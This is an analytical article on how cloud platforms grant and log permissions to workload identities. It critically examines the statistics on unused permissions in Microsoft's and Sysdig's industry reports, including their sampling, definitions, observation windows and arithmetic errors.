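# How much of their cloud permissions workload identities use

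## How cloud permissions are granted, logged and counted as unused

Cloud computing means renting machines, storage and software services from a company that runs them in its own data centres. The three largest providers are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. A program on a rented machine usually relies on other cloud services. For example, an online shop fetches product pictures from a storage service and writes its orders to a database. Each of those steps is a request to the provider, which has to establish who is making the request and whether to allow it. The provider identifies a person by a user account and a program by a workload identity.

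Since 2021 several companies that sell cloud security products have compared the permissions workload identities hold with the actions in customers' logs, and reported that most of the permissions go unused. The meaning of these figures depends on how customers grant permissions, which actions the logs record and how far back the count goes.

Microsoft defines a workload identity as an identity that a customer assigns to software, such as an application, script or container, so that it can authenticate to other services and use them. Microsoft says the industry uses the term inconsistently, and the providers use different names. On AWS, the usual form is a role attached to a virtual machine. Azure has service principals, which represent an application inside one customer's directory, and managed identities, a type of service principal that saves developers from handling credentials. Google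 Cloud has service accounts. Software that runs outside a cloud can also need a workload identity there. For example, GitHub Actions, a service that runs build and deployment scripts, needs one before it can change anything in a customer's Azure subscription.

A permission is the right of an identity to perform one kind of action on a cloud resource, such as reading a file in a storage bucket or starting a virtual machine. Microsoft's *2021 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2021) counted over 40,000 permissions across the three platforms and classed nearly half as high-risk, meaning that their misuse could interrupt a service or leak data. Administrators do not choose from so many permissions one at a time, and the shortcuts they take instead account for much of the surplus.

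### Policies, roles and wildcards

AWS controls permissions through policies. A policy is a short structured document that names actions, the resources they apply to, and whether it allows or denies them. An administrator attaches policies to a user or to a role, which is an identity that software or a person takes on for a limited session. AWS denies any action that no policy allows. AWS's *How permissions and policies provide access management* gives the example of a policy that allows every action of DynamoDB, a database service, on a single table named Books. A user with only that policy can perform any DynamoDB action on Books but cannot use other tables, AWS's storage service or its virtual machines.

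An asterisk in such a policy works as a wildcard, so "s3:*" covers all actions of Amazon S3, the AWS storage service. AWS's *IAM JSON policy elements* (2025) also shows wildcards inside a name, as in "iam:*AccessKey*", which matches the actions for creating, deleting, listing and updating access keys. When AWS adds an action to S3, every identity with "s3:*" gains it the same day, so the identity's permission count rises without anyone at the customer deciding to grant more.

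The other shortcut is to use a bundle of permissions prewritten by the provider. AWS maintains ready-made policies and advises newcomers to start with them. Azure and Google Cloud grant most permissions through such bundles, and on those platforms "role" means the bundle itself, which an administrator assigns to an identity. Azure's Contributor role lets its holder create, change and delete almost any resource within its scope. Google Cloud's Editor and Owner roles are similarly broad. A bundle has to suit thousands of customers, so it will contain actions that a given job never performs.

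Workload identities can also inherit broad permissions. Google Cloud arranges a customer's resources in a tree, with an organisation at the top, folders beneath it and projects beneath those. A role granted on a folder applies to every project in it. This is why Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2023) counted over-permissive Owner and Editor roles that Google Cloud service accounts inherit from a folder or organisation, as well as those attached directly. Azure has a comparable tree of management groups, subscriptions and resource groups.

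In AWS, by contrast, organisation-wide service control policies limit what identities in an account can do but grant nothing. An identity's own policy may therefore list an action that the organisation forbids. A storage bucket's policy can also grant access to an identity whose own policies never mention the bucket. AWS's tool for finding unused permissions checks only the identity's policies, not service control policies or policies on resources. A count of granted permissions made this way includes some that would fail if used and misses some that would work.

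### One request, from credential to log

The rest of this section uses a hypothetical backup job as its example. The job runs every night on an AWS virtual machine and copies a company's database into an S3 bucket. At 2 a.m., it sends S3 a request to write one file.

The request needs a credential, a piece of secret data that proves which identity is making the request. This may be a long-lived access key that an administrator created and pasted into the job's configuration. Such a key works until someone disables or deletes it, and a copy left in an old code repository works as well as the original. The credential may instead be short-lived. If the virtual machine has a role, AWS supplies the machine with temporary credentials, which last from a few minutes to several hours, according to AWS's *Temporary security credentials in IAM*. After that, AWS stops recognising them and the software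 has to fetch new ones. AWS advises customers to assign roles to their computing resources and to keep long-lived keys off them. Azure's managed identities work on the same principle. Each virtual machine can reach a local address that issues tokens for its identity, so there is no stored secret to steal.

A short-lived credential limits how long a thief can use it, but doesn't by itself limit what the thief can do in that time, because it normally carries every permission the role has. AWS lets the requester narrow a single session, but only by adding an extra policy. The role keeps its standing permissions even when no backup is running, and the job can renew the credential every few hours for as long as the role exists. A company can therefore replace all its old keys without removing any unused permissions.

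When the job uses its credential, AWS first authenticates the identity. It then uses the details of the request to find out which policies apply, and evaluates them in the order that AWS (2025) describes. AWS denies requests by default. An explicit deny in any applicable policy ends the evaluation, whatever the other policies allow. If there is none, the organisation-wide limits on permissions must allow the action. There must then be an explicit allow, which within a single account can usually come from either the identity's own policies or the bucket's. Finally, any limits on that particular identity or session must also allow the action. Our job's role has an allow for writing objects and nothing denies it, so S3 stores the file.

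By default, AWS does not enter this request in the audit log, the provider's record of who did what to which resource and when. Security teams read the log after an incident, and the studies of unused permissions depend on it or on summaries of it.

### What the logs record by default

All three providers separate operations on resources from operations on the data inside them. Creating a storage bucket or changing who may open it is a management, administrative or control-plane operation, depending on the provider's term. Reading a file from the bucket is a data-plane operation. Default logging covers management operations far more fully than data-plane operations.

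Trails in CloudTrail, AWS's audit service, log management events by default but not data events. AWS's *Logging data events* lists several kinds of data events, including reading, writing and deleting objects in S3 and running functions in Lambda, a service that executes small programs on demand. Customers can log these events for an additional charge. AWS recommends doing so for buckets with sensitive data, since otherwise an investigator has no record of which objects an intruder read.

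Google Cloud always writes Admin Activity logs, and customers cannot turn them off. According to Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview*, Data Access logs are off by default except in BigQuery, a data-analysis service, because they can be large. Data Access logs record calls that read a resource's configuration as well as access to data.

Azure's activity log needs no setup. According to Microsoft's *Activity log in Azure Monitor*, it mostly records creations, updates and deletions, and typically doesn't capture reads. Separate resource logs record when a secret is fetched from a key vault or a database is queried, but Azure collects these logs only after the customer configures them.

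| Provider | Recorded by default | Recorded only if the customer switches it on |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | Management events, such as changing a policy | Reads, writes and deletions of S3 objects; runs of Lambda functions |
| Azure | Creation, change and deletion of resources; seldom reads | Operations on data, such as fetching a secret or querying a database |
| Google Cloud | Changes to the configuration or metadata of resources | Reads of configuration, and reads and writes of customer data, except in BigQuery |

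A monitoring script on Azure or Google Cloud that only lists machines and reads their settings could run every minute for a year and leave almost no trace in the default logs. Anyone who measured activity from those logs alone would think the script's identity was dormant, meaning that it holds permissions but uses none of them.

### The usage ratio and the permissions gap

Two quantities recur in the measurements, and both require an observation window, the period of log data within which an identity must exercise a permission for it to count as used.

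*Usage ratio = permissions used at least once in the window ÷ permissions granted*

*Permissions gap = permissions granted − permissions used in the window*

Microsoft's reports introduced the term "gap" in 2021 for the difference between the permissions identities hold and those they use. The gap is also commonly given as a share of the permissions granted, which equals one minus the usage ratio.

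Suppose the backup job's role holds 200 permissions, and the job uses six of them over 90 days. It uses three to create disk snapshots (copies of a whole disk at one moment), label them, and delete old ones. It uses the other three to read, write and delete objects in the storage bucket. The usage ratio is 6 ÷ 200, or 3%. The gap is 194 permissions, or 97%.

Twice a year the job also copies a snapshot to a second region and changes the copy's sharing settings, which takes two more permissions. A 90-day window can easily fall between these copies. Lengthening the window to 200 days ensures that it includes one, which raises the number of used permissions to eight and the ratio to 4%.

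The company also rehearses a recovery once a year. The job creates a disk from a snapshot, attaches it to a test machine, starts the machine and then deletes the disk, which uses four more permissions. Because 90 days is roughly a quarter of a year, someone checking the last 90 days of use would miss these permissions on about three days out of four, and might conclude that the role doesn't need them. If the company then removed them, it would discover the mistake at the next rehearsal or during a real recovery. A 400-day window always includes a rehearsal, and brings the total to 12 of 200 permissions used, or 6%.

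The default log, by contrast, lowers the figure because it omits three of the six permissions in regular use. These three are for objects in the bucket, and their use is recorded only if the company has paid for data events. A count based on the default log therefore finds three used permissions and a ratio of 1.5%. It treats the permission to write a file to the bucket as unused, although no backup could be stored there without it.

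| How someone counts the same job | Used | Held | Usage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days, all actions logged | 6 | 200 | 3% |
| 90 days, default log only | 3 | 200 | 1.5% |
| 200 days, all actions logged, no rehearsal in view | 8 | 200 | 4% |
| 90 days with the rehearsal in view, but not the half-yearly copy | 10 | 200 | 5% |
| 400 days, all actions logged | 12 | 200 | 6% |
| 90 days, whole services counted in place of actions | 2 | 8 | 25% |

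In the last row, the 200 permissions are assumed to belong to eight services, of which the job calls two. AWS reports usage both by service and by action, and for the same behaviour the share used is much higher when counted by service.

Even on the most generous count of actions, the role holds 188 permissions that the job never uses in more than a year. The choice of window and log affects whether the gap is large less than it affects which permissions fall in it. An administrator has to know which permissions those are before deleting any.

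A 90-day window is common. Microsoft's 2023 report, for example, defines an identity as inactive if it has used none of its permissions for that long. The period was probably chosen partly for convenience, since Azure deletes activity log entries after 90 days unless the customer exports them, and CloudTrail's searchable event history also covers 90 days. AWS keeps a separate summary, "last accessed information", which tracks the use of whole services for at least 400 days in most regions. For individual actions, tracking began in April 2020 for S3, in April 2021 for virtual machines, Lambda and the identity service, and in May 2023 for everything else.

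That summary doesn't cover data-plane actions, so it omits the three object permissions of our backup job. It also omits "iam:PassRole", which lets an identity hand a role to a service, for instance when it starts a new virtual machine. This permission is sensitive because an identity that can hand a powerful role to a machine it controls can then act with that role's permissions. At the level of whole services, the data can overstate use because AWS counts every attempt at access, including the ones it refused. AWS warns customers in *View last accessed information for IAM* against deciding on permissions solely because tracking information is absent.

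The usage ratio for a group of identities depends on how their usage is combined. For example, the company also has a small program that forwards log files and uses 8 of its 10 permissions. Together, this program and the backup job use 14 of 210 permissions, or 6.7%, while the average of their separate ratios (80% and 3%) is 41.5%. It is also true that half of the identities use less than 5% of their permissions. All three statements are correct, but readers could form quite different impressions of how wasteful this company is depending on which one they see.

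The ratio also does not measure how many resources a permission covers. A job that can read every bucket in the company but reads only one counts as having used its permission to read objects, so it scores the same as a job whose policy names only that bucket. This is a serious omission when assessing the damage a stolen credential could do, because a role with a high usage ratio can still have broad access.

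### Why teams grant more than the job needs

People judge permission use against the principle of least privilege, which holds that every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges necessary for the job. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder stated it this way in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) and argued for it mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. The usage ratio measures only which permissions a job has used recently, so a role with no unnecessary permissions could still have a ratio well below 100%. The yearly rehearsal, for example, needs its four permissions but doesn't use them for most of the year.

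Most roles have far more permissions than they need, in large part because people notice a missing permission much sooner than an extra one. If the backup role lacks permission to label snapshots, the job fails with an error on its first night, and an engineer has to find the missing line. The engineer may well add a wildcard to avoid repeating the search the next day. If the role has 188 permissions too many, the backup runs normally, with no alarms or complaints. The extra permissions do harm only if someone steals the credential or the program misbehaves, possibly years later and quite possibly when another team is responsible.

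Teams also grant too much because they usually write the policy before the software has seen real use, when nobody knows exactly which actions it will call and a generous guess is the quickest way to get it working. They then leave the policy unchanged as the software changes. When engineers remove a feature, its permissions stay on the role, because revoking them would bring no visible benefit to the engineers and might break a working job. Microsoft adds that it is hard to track when a workload identity should be revoked. An employee's departure date makes this easier for human accounts.

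The providers sell or include tools that propose cuts based on recorded activity, but these tools miss any activity that wasn't recorded. The backup job's 3% is realistic. Microsoft based its 2021 report on risk assessments covering more than 150 organisations, and found that over 90% of identities used less than 5% of the permissions they held.

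## Microsoft's permissions-gap reports, 2021 to 2024

The finding that over 90% of identities use less than 5% of their permissions predates Microsoft's 2021 report. CloudKnox Security published it in April 2021, using software that compared the permissions identities held with those they used. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, reported the finding, and Virtualization Review (2021) gave the sample as 150 organisations around the world. Microsoft bought CloudKnox later that year and published its own report. Other results in that report match CloudKnox's press release. For example, both give the share of Azure subscriptions with over-permissive Contributor roles as more than 70%. Microsoft probably reused CloudKnox's assessments, so the two reports should count as one measurement.

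Microsoft later renamed the software Entra Permissions Management and published two more editions using data it collected. According to the product's *Frequently asked questions (FAQs)*, the software collected each identity's assigned permissions, activity logs and information about resources, for both people and software. The last edition, the *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* (2024), covers cloud security in general and has one chapter on identities and permissions, with data for 2023.

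| | 2021 edition | 2023 edition | 2024 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | Risk assessments at over 150 organisations | Over 500 risk assessments | 209 million identities in customers' clouds |
| Permissions in the three clouds' catalogues | Over 40,000 | Over 40,000 | Over 51,000 |
| Definition of a dormant identity | None given | No permission used in 90 days | No login or permission used in 90 days |
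| Permissions used, all identities | Over 90% of identities use under 5% | 1% | 2% |
| Permissions used, workload identities | Not given | Under 5% | 3% |
| Administrator identities | Not given | Over 50% of identities | Over 50% of identities |
| Dormant workload identities | Over 40% | Over 80% | 40% |

The samples differ in kind as well as size. Microsoft's announcement of the second edition, *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks report now published* (Simons, 2023), ends by offering a free risk assessment. Organisations that accepted such offers presumably supplied the data for the first two editions. They may have been unusually worried about their permissions or unusually careful with them, so it is hard to say which way this biases the results. Microsoft doesn't describe the organisations' size or industry, or say whether one organisation could account for several of the 500 assessments.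 It also doesn't say how many customers the 2024 edition covers.

Some of the numbers in the 2024 edition are also inconsistent. Microsoft writes that there are ten workload identities for every human one, as it did in 2023, but its counts of 174.3 million and 34.5 million give a ratio of five to one. Its summary of the report puts workload identities at 83% of the total, which matches the counts. The ten-to-one ratio may be an average across organisations, since Microsoft gives fifty to one for small and medium-sized businesses, or it may be left over from the previous edition. Microsoft also says that the catalogue grew 22%, from "over 40,000" permissions to 51,000. Growth from exactly 40,000 would be 27.5%, but 22% would be right if the starting figure was about 41,800.

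### What a usage ratio of 1% or 2% can mean

The 2021 result is the share of identities below a threshold, while the later editions give a single percentage for all identities, so one cannot be converted into the other. If 90% of identities use less than 5% of their permissions, the remaining 10% could use anything from almost none to all of theirs. The average over identities could then be close to zero or as high as 14.5% (0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 100%). Microsoft nevertheless announced in 2023 that the permissions gap had increased, because identities were now using only 1% of their permissions. The average could also have been 1% in 2021. Microsoft's *CloudKnox Permissions Management CIEM White Paper* had blurred the difference by repeating the 2021 finding as "less than 5%" without mentioning that it applied to 90% of identities.

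The 1% in the 2023 edition looks like a description of how software behaves, but dormant identities could account for most of it. Suppose that 80% of identities are dormant and the rest use 5% of their permissions. The average usage ratio is

*0.8 × 0% + 0.2 × 5% = 1%*

If a company with these identities deleted the dormant ones, its average would rise to 5%, even though no running program had lost a permission. If the dormant share fell only to 40%, the average would be 0.6 × 5%, or 3%. Microsoft reported the same average for workload identities in 2024, when it put their dormant share at 40%. The reported ratios are therefore compatible with active software that used the same small fraction of its permissions throughout.

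The ratio also falls for administrator identities when the catalogue grows, because they can perform every action a provider adds. An administrator that uses 400 of 40,000 permissions has a ratio of 1%. When the catalogue reaches 51,000, the same administrator doing the same work has a ratio of 0.78%. No single cloud offers the whole catalogue, but the effect within one cloud is the same if its own list grows at that rate. Identities whose policies name each action separately are not affected, but by Microsoft's count, over half of all identities are administrators.

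Between the last two editions, the reported ratio rose from 1% to 2%, even though the number of available permissions also grew. To reach 2% of 51,000 permissions, our administrator would have to use 1,020 of them, about two and a half times as many as before. But Microsoft gives only whole percentages, so an increase from 1.4% to 1.6% would also appear as a change from 1% to 2%, as would one from 0.6% to 2.4%. The reports therefore don't show whether the share of permissions used barely rose or quadrupled.

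The two ratios in the 2024 edition, 3% for workload identities and 2% for all identities, need more explanation. Workload identities make up 83.5% of the two groups together. If both ratios were exact averages over identities, and *h* stood for the average among people, then

*0.835 × 3% + 0.165 × h = 2%*

The first term alone is 2.5%, so people would have to use a negative share of their permissions. Rounding can remove the contradiction. For example, if workload identities used 2.7% and people 1%, the overall average would be 2.4%, and Microsoft would have rounded the workload and overall figures to 3% and 2%. This explanation works only if the average for workload identities was between 2.5% and just under 3%.

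Microsoft may instead have pooled the permissions of all identities, which gives more weight to identities that hold many. If people held half of all granted permissions and used 1% of them, while workload identities held the other half and used 3%, the overall ratio would be 2%. In that case, each person would hold on average about five times as many permissions as each workload identity.

Microsoft's figures rule out a third reading, the literal one, in which 51,000 different permissions were granted and anyone used only 2% of them, or about 1,020 kinds of action. Any action a workload identity performed would also count toward the total for all identities, so the share for workload identities could not exceed the overall share. Microsoft reports 3% for workload identities and 2% for all identities, so it must have counted grants to identities in some form, though it doesn't say which.

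### Administrator identities

Microsoft classed more than half of all identities as administrators in both later editions, calling them "super admins" in 2023 and "super identities" in 2024. These administrators have access to all permissions and resources. According to the 2023 edition, they used less than 2% of their permissions. In 2021, Microsoft did not give the share of identities that were administrators, but it found that over half of enterprises had identities that could make themselves administrators.

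Half is a surprisingly high share for a right that most companies try to limit to a few people, and the scope of the definition may partly explain it. In 2024 Microsoft defined a super identity as one with access across a customer's entire cloud estate, but in the same chapter it warned of the risk when a single Azure subscription, AWS account or Google Cloud project has several super identities. This suggests that Microsoft may have classified identities within each account or project. A script with full control of one small test project would then count as a super identity, although it could do nothing elsewhere in the company. Microsoft doesn't list the roles it counted, so this is a guess.

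The 2024 edition also reports a shift from human administrators to workload identities, from a ratio of four to six in 2022 to three to seven in 2023. The 2022 ratio implies that 60% of administrators were workload identities, which doesn't fit well with the previous edition, where Microsoft put the share at over 40%. Simons wrote simply "40%". Either "over 40%" was a very loose way of describing 60%, or somebody reversed the ratio when preparing the later report. If the ratio was reversed, the share would have risen from 40% to 70%, a much larger change than Microsoft reported.

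If the three-to-seven ratio applies to all 209 million identities together, at least 104 million of them would be administrators, including 31 million people and 73 million workload identities. That is 91% of people and 42% of workload identities, and it seems unlikely that nine in ten people with cloud access had permission to do everything. Microsoft's summary describes the ratio as that of "the average organization", which can differ a good deal from the ratio across all identities. The direction of the shift may well be right, since workload identities are multiplying faster than human ones, but these figures are a poor guide to the number of workload administrators.

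### The three clouds and their unrotated keys

The first two editions include separate findings for each cloud. They use different measures for each provider and sometimes change the unit between editions.

| Cloud | 2021 edition | 2023 edition |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | Two-thirds of organisations have virtual machines with access to all S3 buckets | Over 70% of accounts have such machines; over 40% of identities are dormant |
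| Azure | Over 70% of subscriptions have identities with over-permissive Contributor roles | Over 85% of companies have them; over 70% of identities are dormant; over 45% are administrators |
| Google Cloud | Over 80% of projects have service accounts with over-permissive Owner or Editor roles | Over 60% of projects have them; over 70% of identities are administrators |

The rise in the Azure figures from 70% to 85% may not reflect a deterioration, because the first figure counts subscriptions and the second counts companies. A company can have many subscriptions and is counted if even one has an over-permissive Contributor, so the company figure would usually be higher than the subscription figure in the same data. Only the Google Cloud row keeps the same unit, and its share fell by about 20 points between two different samples.

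Google Cloud had a higher share of administrators than Azure (over 70% against over 45%), which would fit its inheritance of broad roles from folders and organisations. The gap in dormancy between AWS and Azure might be partly due to Azure's activity log not recording reads. Microsoft later changed the checks for inactive Azure identities in another product, Defender for Cloud, to take read permissions into account, saying this would make them more accurate. It is not known whether the reports also failed to account for reads.

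The AWS finding on storage is the most concrete. An intruder who takes over one of these virtual machines can open every S3 bucket the machine's role covers. Unlike the usage ratio, this measure reflects how many resources a permission applies to.

Microsoft also looked for old keys that organisations had not rotated. Rotating a key means replacing it with a new one and disabling the old one, so that any stolen copy stops working. Microsoft recommends doing this every 90 days. In the 2023 edition, it reported that over 45% of organisations on AWS had access keys that had not been rotated for at least six months. The 2021 edition mentions the same problem without a percentage. On Google Cloud, over 85% of organisations in 2021 and over 50% in 2023 had service account keys that they managed themselves and did not rotate, but Microsoft doesn't state how long a key had to go without rotation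 to be counted. The 2024 edition has no comparable figure.

These percentages count organisations with at least one such key, so they depend heavily on how many keys an organisation has. If each key had a 1% chance of being overdue, independently of the others, an organisation with 60 keys would have a 45% chance of at least one overdue key, and one with 200 keys would have an 87% chance. The drop on Google Cloud from 85% to 50% could come from better habits or from a sample with more small organisations. The percentages also don't measure what the old keys could do, so a forgotten key to an administrator account counts the same as a key that can only read a public price list.

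### The Permission Creep Index

Microsoft's product also had a score, the Permission Creep Index, that was meant to reflect danger better than a count of unused permissions. In 2021 Microsoft described the index as a function of the number of unused high-risk permissions an identity has and the number of resources it can access.

Microsoft's *View key statistics and data about your authorization system*, a help page for the product, gives the fullest account of the scores. Each identity gets a score from 0 to 100, and lower is better. Scores up to 33 are low, 34 to 67 medium, and 68 or above high. An identity with a high score has many high-risk permissions that it doesn't use and can reach many resources. One with a low score has few high-risk permissions, uses all its permissions and reaches few resources.

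Two roles might each hold 200 permissions and use only 6 of them, a usage ratio of 3%. If the first can only read settings in a test project and the second can delete disks throughout the company, the second should have a much higher index. This makes the index more useful than the ratio for deciding which role to fix first.

Microsoft did not publish the formula, however. The help page omits how the two quantities combine, how many unused permissions count as "many", and whether an identity's reach is a number of resources or a share of the customer's total. Nobody outside the company can recalculate a score or check it against another vendor's. If the index used the plain number of unused permissions, as the 2021 wording suggests, it would have the same weakness as the usage ratio when the catalogue grows. Each high-risk action a provider added would raise an administrator's score unless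 the formula corrected for it.

The 2024 edition uses the index only for customers who had used the product since 2022, whose overall score improved by 21 points. Microsoft gives neither the starting score nor the number of customers. A drop from 50 to 29 would move an organisation from the medium band to the low one, but a drop from 90 to 69 would leave it in the high band.

### Did the product halve the number of dormant identities?

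According to the three editions, the share of dormant workload identities rose from over 40% to over 80%, then fell to 40%. In the 2024 edition, Microsoft presented the fall as evidence that Permissions Management had helped organisations manage these identities by making them visible, and said that organisations were also beginning to see the importance of the problem.

The product could have had such an effect. It listed dormant identities and could remove unused permissions automatically, and a security team shown 10,000 unused accounts will probably delete some of them. The 21-point improvement in the index also supports Microsoft's claim, because it was measured in the same customers over time. But it covers only customers who kept the product, and there was no comparison group. A customer can also improve its index by cutting the permissions of active identities without deleting any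 dormant ones.

The fall in dormancy from 80% to 40% compares two different groups. The 80% comes from the edition based on risk assessments, which Microsoft offered to potential customers, and the 40% comes from the clouds of existing customers. A customer paying $125 a year for each machine or other billable resource probably takes permissions seriously, and may have had fewer dormant identities before installing the product. To measure the product's effect, Microsoft would have needed to compare the share of dormant identities among the same customers before and after they installed it, preferably alongside similar organisations that didn't use it.

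Microsoft may also have calculated the two figures differently. Simons called the 80% an "average percentage", which suggests that Microsoft worked out a percentage for each organisation and then took the mean. In 2024 it gave the 40% as a share of 174.3 million identities. These methods can give very different results. For example, if nine small organisations each had 1,000 workload identities, 85% of them dormant, and one large organisation had 100,000, 35% of them dormant, the mean of the ten percentages would be 80%. Counted together, 42,650 of the 109,000 identities would be dormant, or 39%. A change of method could therefore halve the figure even if nobody deleted any identities.

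Other figures in the 2023 edition also suggest that its numbers don't all come from one pool of identities. With ten workload identities for each human one and over 80% of the workload identities dormant, at least 73% of all identities would have to be dormant, even if every human identity was active. Microsoft reported "over 60%", which is consistent with that result but would be an odd way to describe it.

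The definition of a dormant identity changed as well, and in 2024 the identity also had to have gone without logging in. A program that logs in every night and then performs only actions missing from the logs would be dormant under the 2023 definition and active under the 2024 one. The assessments might also have used shorter log histories. Microsoft told customers they would see results within hours of connecting their accounts, but it doesn't say how far back the logs went at that point. If an assessment had only a few weeks of logs for some customers, it would have counted monthly and quarterly jobs as dormant.

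Even without any of these changes, the percentage of dormant identities could have fallen without customers removing any. In 2023, 40% of identities were dormant, or about 70 million. If the same 70 million had made up 80% of the total a year earlier, the total would have been 87 million, and adding 87 million active identities would explain the whole fall. That would be very fast growth, and Microsoft gives no total for 2022 to check it against, but slower growth could still account for part of the change.

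The earlier rise from 40% to 80% is no easier to interpret. In a 2021 press release, CloudKnox stated that more than 40% of AWS roles were "inactive or over permissioned". The matching number suggests that this was the source of Microsoft's 2021 figure. If so, the figure covered only one cloud and included active roles with too many permissions, and the apparent doubling would compare two different quantities. Changes in the sample and definitions could also account for the entire later fall, so although the product may have helped many customers, the series cannot show how much it contributed.

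### The end of the series

Microsoft withdrew the product in 2025. On 1 April, Dadzie (2025) told customers in *Important change announcement* that sales to most new customers would stop that day and support would end on 1 October. Microsoft later moved the end of support to 1 November to give customers more time to migrate. It said it wanted to focus on areas where its products stood out and leave neighbouring ones to partners, and it recommended a product from another vendor, Delinea. Directions on Microsoft (2025), an independent analyst firm, noted that Microsoft offered no direct replacement and took this as a sign that few customers may have adopted the product. Microsoft said in its instructions for leaving the service that it would delete the associated data collection at retirement.

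Microsoft had planned to continue parts of the analysis in Defender for Cloud, its broader security product. Goldstein (2025), in *The Future of CIEM in Microsoft Defender for Cloud*, promised that the product would keep comparing assigned permissions with actual use and tracking inactive identities. CIEM, or cloud infrastructure entitlement management, is the industry's name for such software. In October, Dadzie (2025), in *11 days remaining*, told customers they would still find the Permission Creep Index there. In December, Microsoft announced that it was dropping the index from Defender for Cloud too.

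Microsoft does not appear to have published a later usage ratio. In April 2026, its page for the withdrawn product still offered the 2024 report and nothing newer. The web page for the Digital Defense Report, Microsoft's annual survey of threats (Microsoft, 2026), lists unnecessary privileges among the weaknesses that attackers exploit but gives no figure for how many permissions go unused. The most recent results in the series therefore describe customers' clouds in 2023, before most companies had AI agents working in them.

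A new dormancy figure from Defender for Cloud would not be comparable with the earlier ones, because Microsoft changed the inactivity check in December 2025. It extended the observation window from 45 to 90 days, exempted identities less than 90 days old, and stopped including AWS serverless and compute identities. The role on our backup job's virtual machine appears to be one of these excluded identities, so the check would no longer flag it if the company cancelled the backups and forgot the role.

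## Sysdig's reports on unused permissions and risky service accounts, 2023 to 2026

Microsoft's ratios end with data for 2023. Sysdig, which sells security software for clouds and containers (programs packaged with everything they need to run), has kept publishing a yearly report on its customers' systems. Sysdig (2023) announced that 90% of granted permissions went unused. Sysdig's *2024 Cloud-Native Security and Usage Report* (2024) put the figure at 98% and described the struggle to assign adequate permissions as "only getting worse". Its *2025 Cloud-Native Security and Usage Report* (2025) repeated the 98% figure without measuring it again and counted organisations with "risky" identities instead.

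| | 2023 edition | 2024 edition | 2025 edition | 2026 edition, as announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions unused, people | 90%, administrators excluded | 98% | No new figure | No figure |
| Permissions unused, workload identities | Over 98% | 98% | No new figure | No figure |
| Observation window | 90 days | Not stated | – | – |
| Workload identities as a share of all | 58% | 63% | 97% after filtering | 97.2% |
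| Which identities are riskier | Not compared | Not compared | Workload identities, "7.5x" | People |

The data come from Sysdig's own customers. The 2023 and 2024 editions each cover thousands of cloud accounts, but Sysdig doesn't say how many organisations own them or how many organisations appear in both years. In 2023 it described the organisations as ranging from mid-market companies to large enterprises, and in 2024 it extended the range down to start-ups. Any change in the results between editions could therefore come from a change in the customers included.

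### Did people and software use fewer permissions in 2024?

The 90% in the 2023 edition applies only to users who are not administrators, over a 90-day window. The next page gives a separate figure for workload identities, which had left more than 98% of their permissions unused for at least 90 days. Sysdig's list of key trends omits both the restriction to non-administrators and the 90-day window, and Isbitski's (2023) summary on the company's blog, *Sysdig 2023 Cloud-Native Security and Usage Report*, shortened the result to "90% of permissions are unused". Anyone who compared the headlines a year later would have concluded that the share of permissions used had dropped from 10% to 2%.

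The share of permissions that workload identities used did not drop. They left more than 98% of their permissions unused in 2023 and 98% in 2024. The entire decline came from human users, who Sysdig reported also used only 2% of their permissions.

Even there, the two figures probably describe different groups. The 2024 edition refers to human identities in general and doesn't exclude administrators, who by Sysdig's own account in 2023 used a small fraction of their permissions. Adding them lowers the ratio although nobody has changed what they do. Suppose a company has 80 ordinary users, who each hold 500 permissions and use 50, and 20 administrators, who each hold 15,000 and use 150. The ordinary users have a ratio of 10%. For everyone together it is

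*(80 × 50 + 20 × 150) ÷ (80 × 500 + 20 × 15,000) = 7,000 ÷ 340,000 = 2.1%*

This explanation holds only if Sysdig pooled all users' permissions. If it averaged each user's ratio instead, the same company's figure would be 8.2%, and nearly nine in ten users would have to be administrators to bring the average down to 2%. Sysdig doesn't state its method for either year.

A fairer starting point for 2023 would include everybody. Workload identities made up 58% of the total that year and used at most 2% of their permissions. If people used 10%, the average over all identities was

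*0.58 × 2% + 0.42 × 10% = 5.4%*

and it was lower still once the administrators' small fraction is taken into account. On this reckoning about 95% of permissions or more were already going unused in 2023. Some real decline in human use may remain after that, but it would be much smaller than the headlines suggest.

Sysdig also doesn't state the observation window for the 98% in 2024, and a shorter window would have lowered the ratio. At least some of its records covered more than a year, because it mentions machine identities with permissions that had gone unused for that long.

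The same passage leaves unclear what Sysdig counts as one permission. It describes "machine identities with hundreds of thousands of unnecessary permissions", but Microsoft's catalogue for all three large clouds had only about 51,000 entries at the time. If a single identity held hundreds of thousands, Sysdig must have counted the same permission more than once, perhaps once for each resource or account it covered. The right to read objects in 100 storage buckets would then count as 100 permissions, and a program that reads only one bucket would use 1% of them instead of 100%. Such a count would reflect how many resources or accounts an identity can reach, which the plain usage ratio misses, but it would not be comparable with Microsoft's figures. The phrase might also refer to the combined permissions of several identities. Sysdig gives no definition that shows which reading is correct.

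Sysdig attributed the worsening to the convenience of granting broad permissions and a lack of regular review. Only 20% of the customers using its type of security platform looked at identities every week. The company conceded that the others might review them less often or with different tools, but concluded that they were "certainly not taking action" on excess permissions. Weekly review is a demanding standard for a role that may not change from year to year, and a team that cleaned up its permissions every quarter would be counted in the other 80%.

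The level for workload identities is more credible than the trend. Sysdig found that they used about 2% of their permissions in both years, and Microsoft reported 3% for 2023. According to Sysdig, tools come with broad default permissions that few people change, and many unused permissions belong to orphaned identities such as expired test accounts. Sysdig doesn't report what share of its identities was dormant, so its 2%, like Microsoft's averages, could reflect abandoned accounts more than running software.

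### How 45 to one became 40,000 to one

In the 2025 edition, Sysdig turned from permissions to the number of identities. The average organisation had 915 users and 41,605 service accounts, Sysdig's term here for workload identities on all three clouds. Sysdig called this "a 40,000x difference", but the ratio is about 45 to one (41,605 ÷ 915). The error seems to come from subtracting one average from the other, which gives 40,690, and treating the result as a multiple. It also appears in the list of key trends and, as "40,000 to 1", in the headline of the press release (Sysdig, 2025).

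The averages are easily distorted. On Azure, Sysdig counted another user each time an employee first logged into an application that used Microsoft's directory to verify identity, so one person with Outlook, Word, Excel and a few other Office programs appeared as seven users. Azure customers had up to 67 times as many "users" as AWS or Google Cloud customers. One organisation had more than 1.6 million service accounts that were not assigned to anything.

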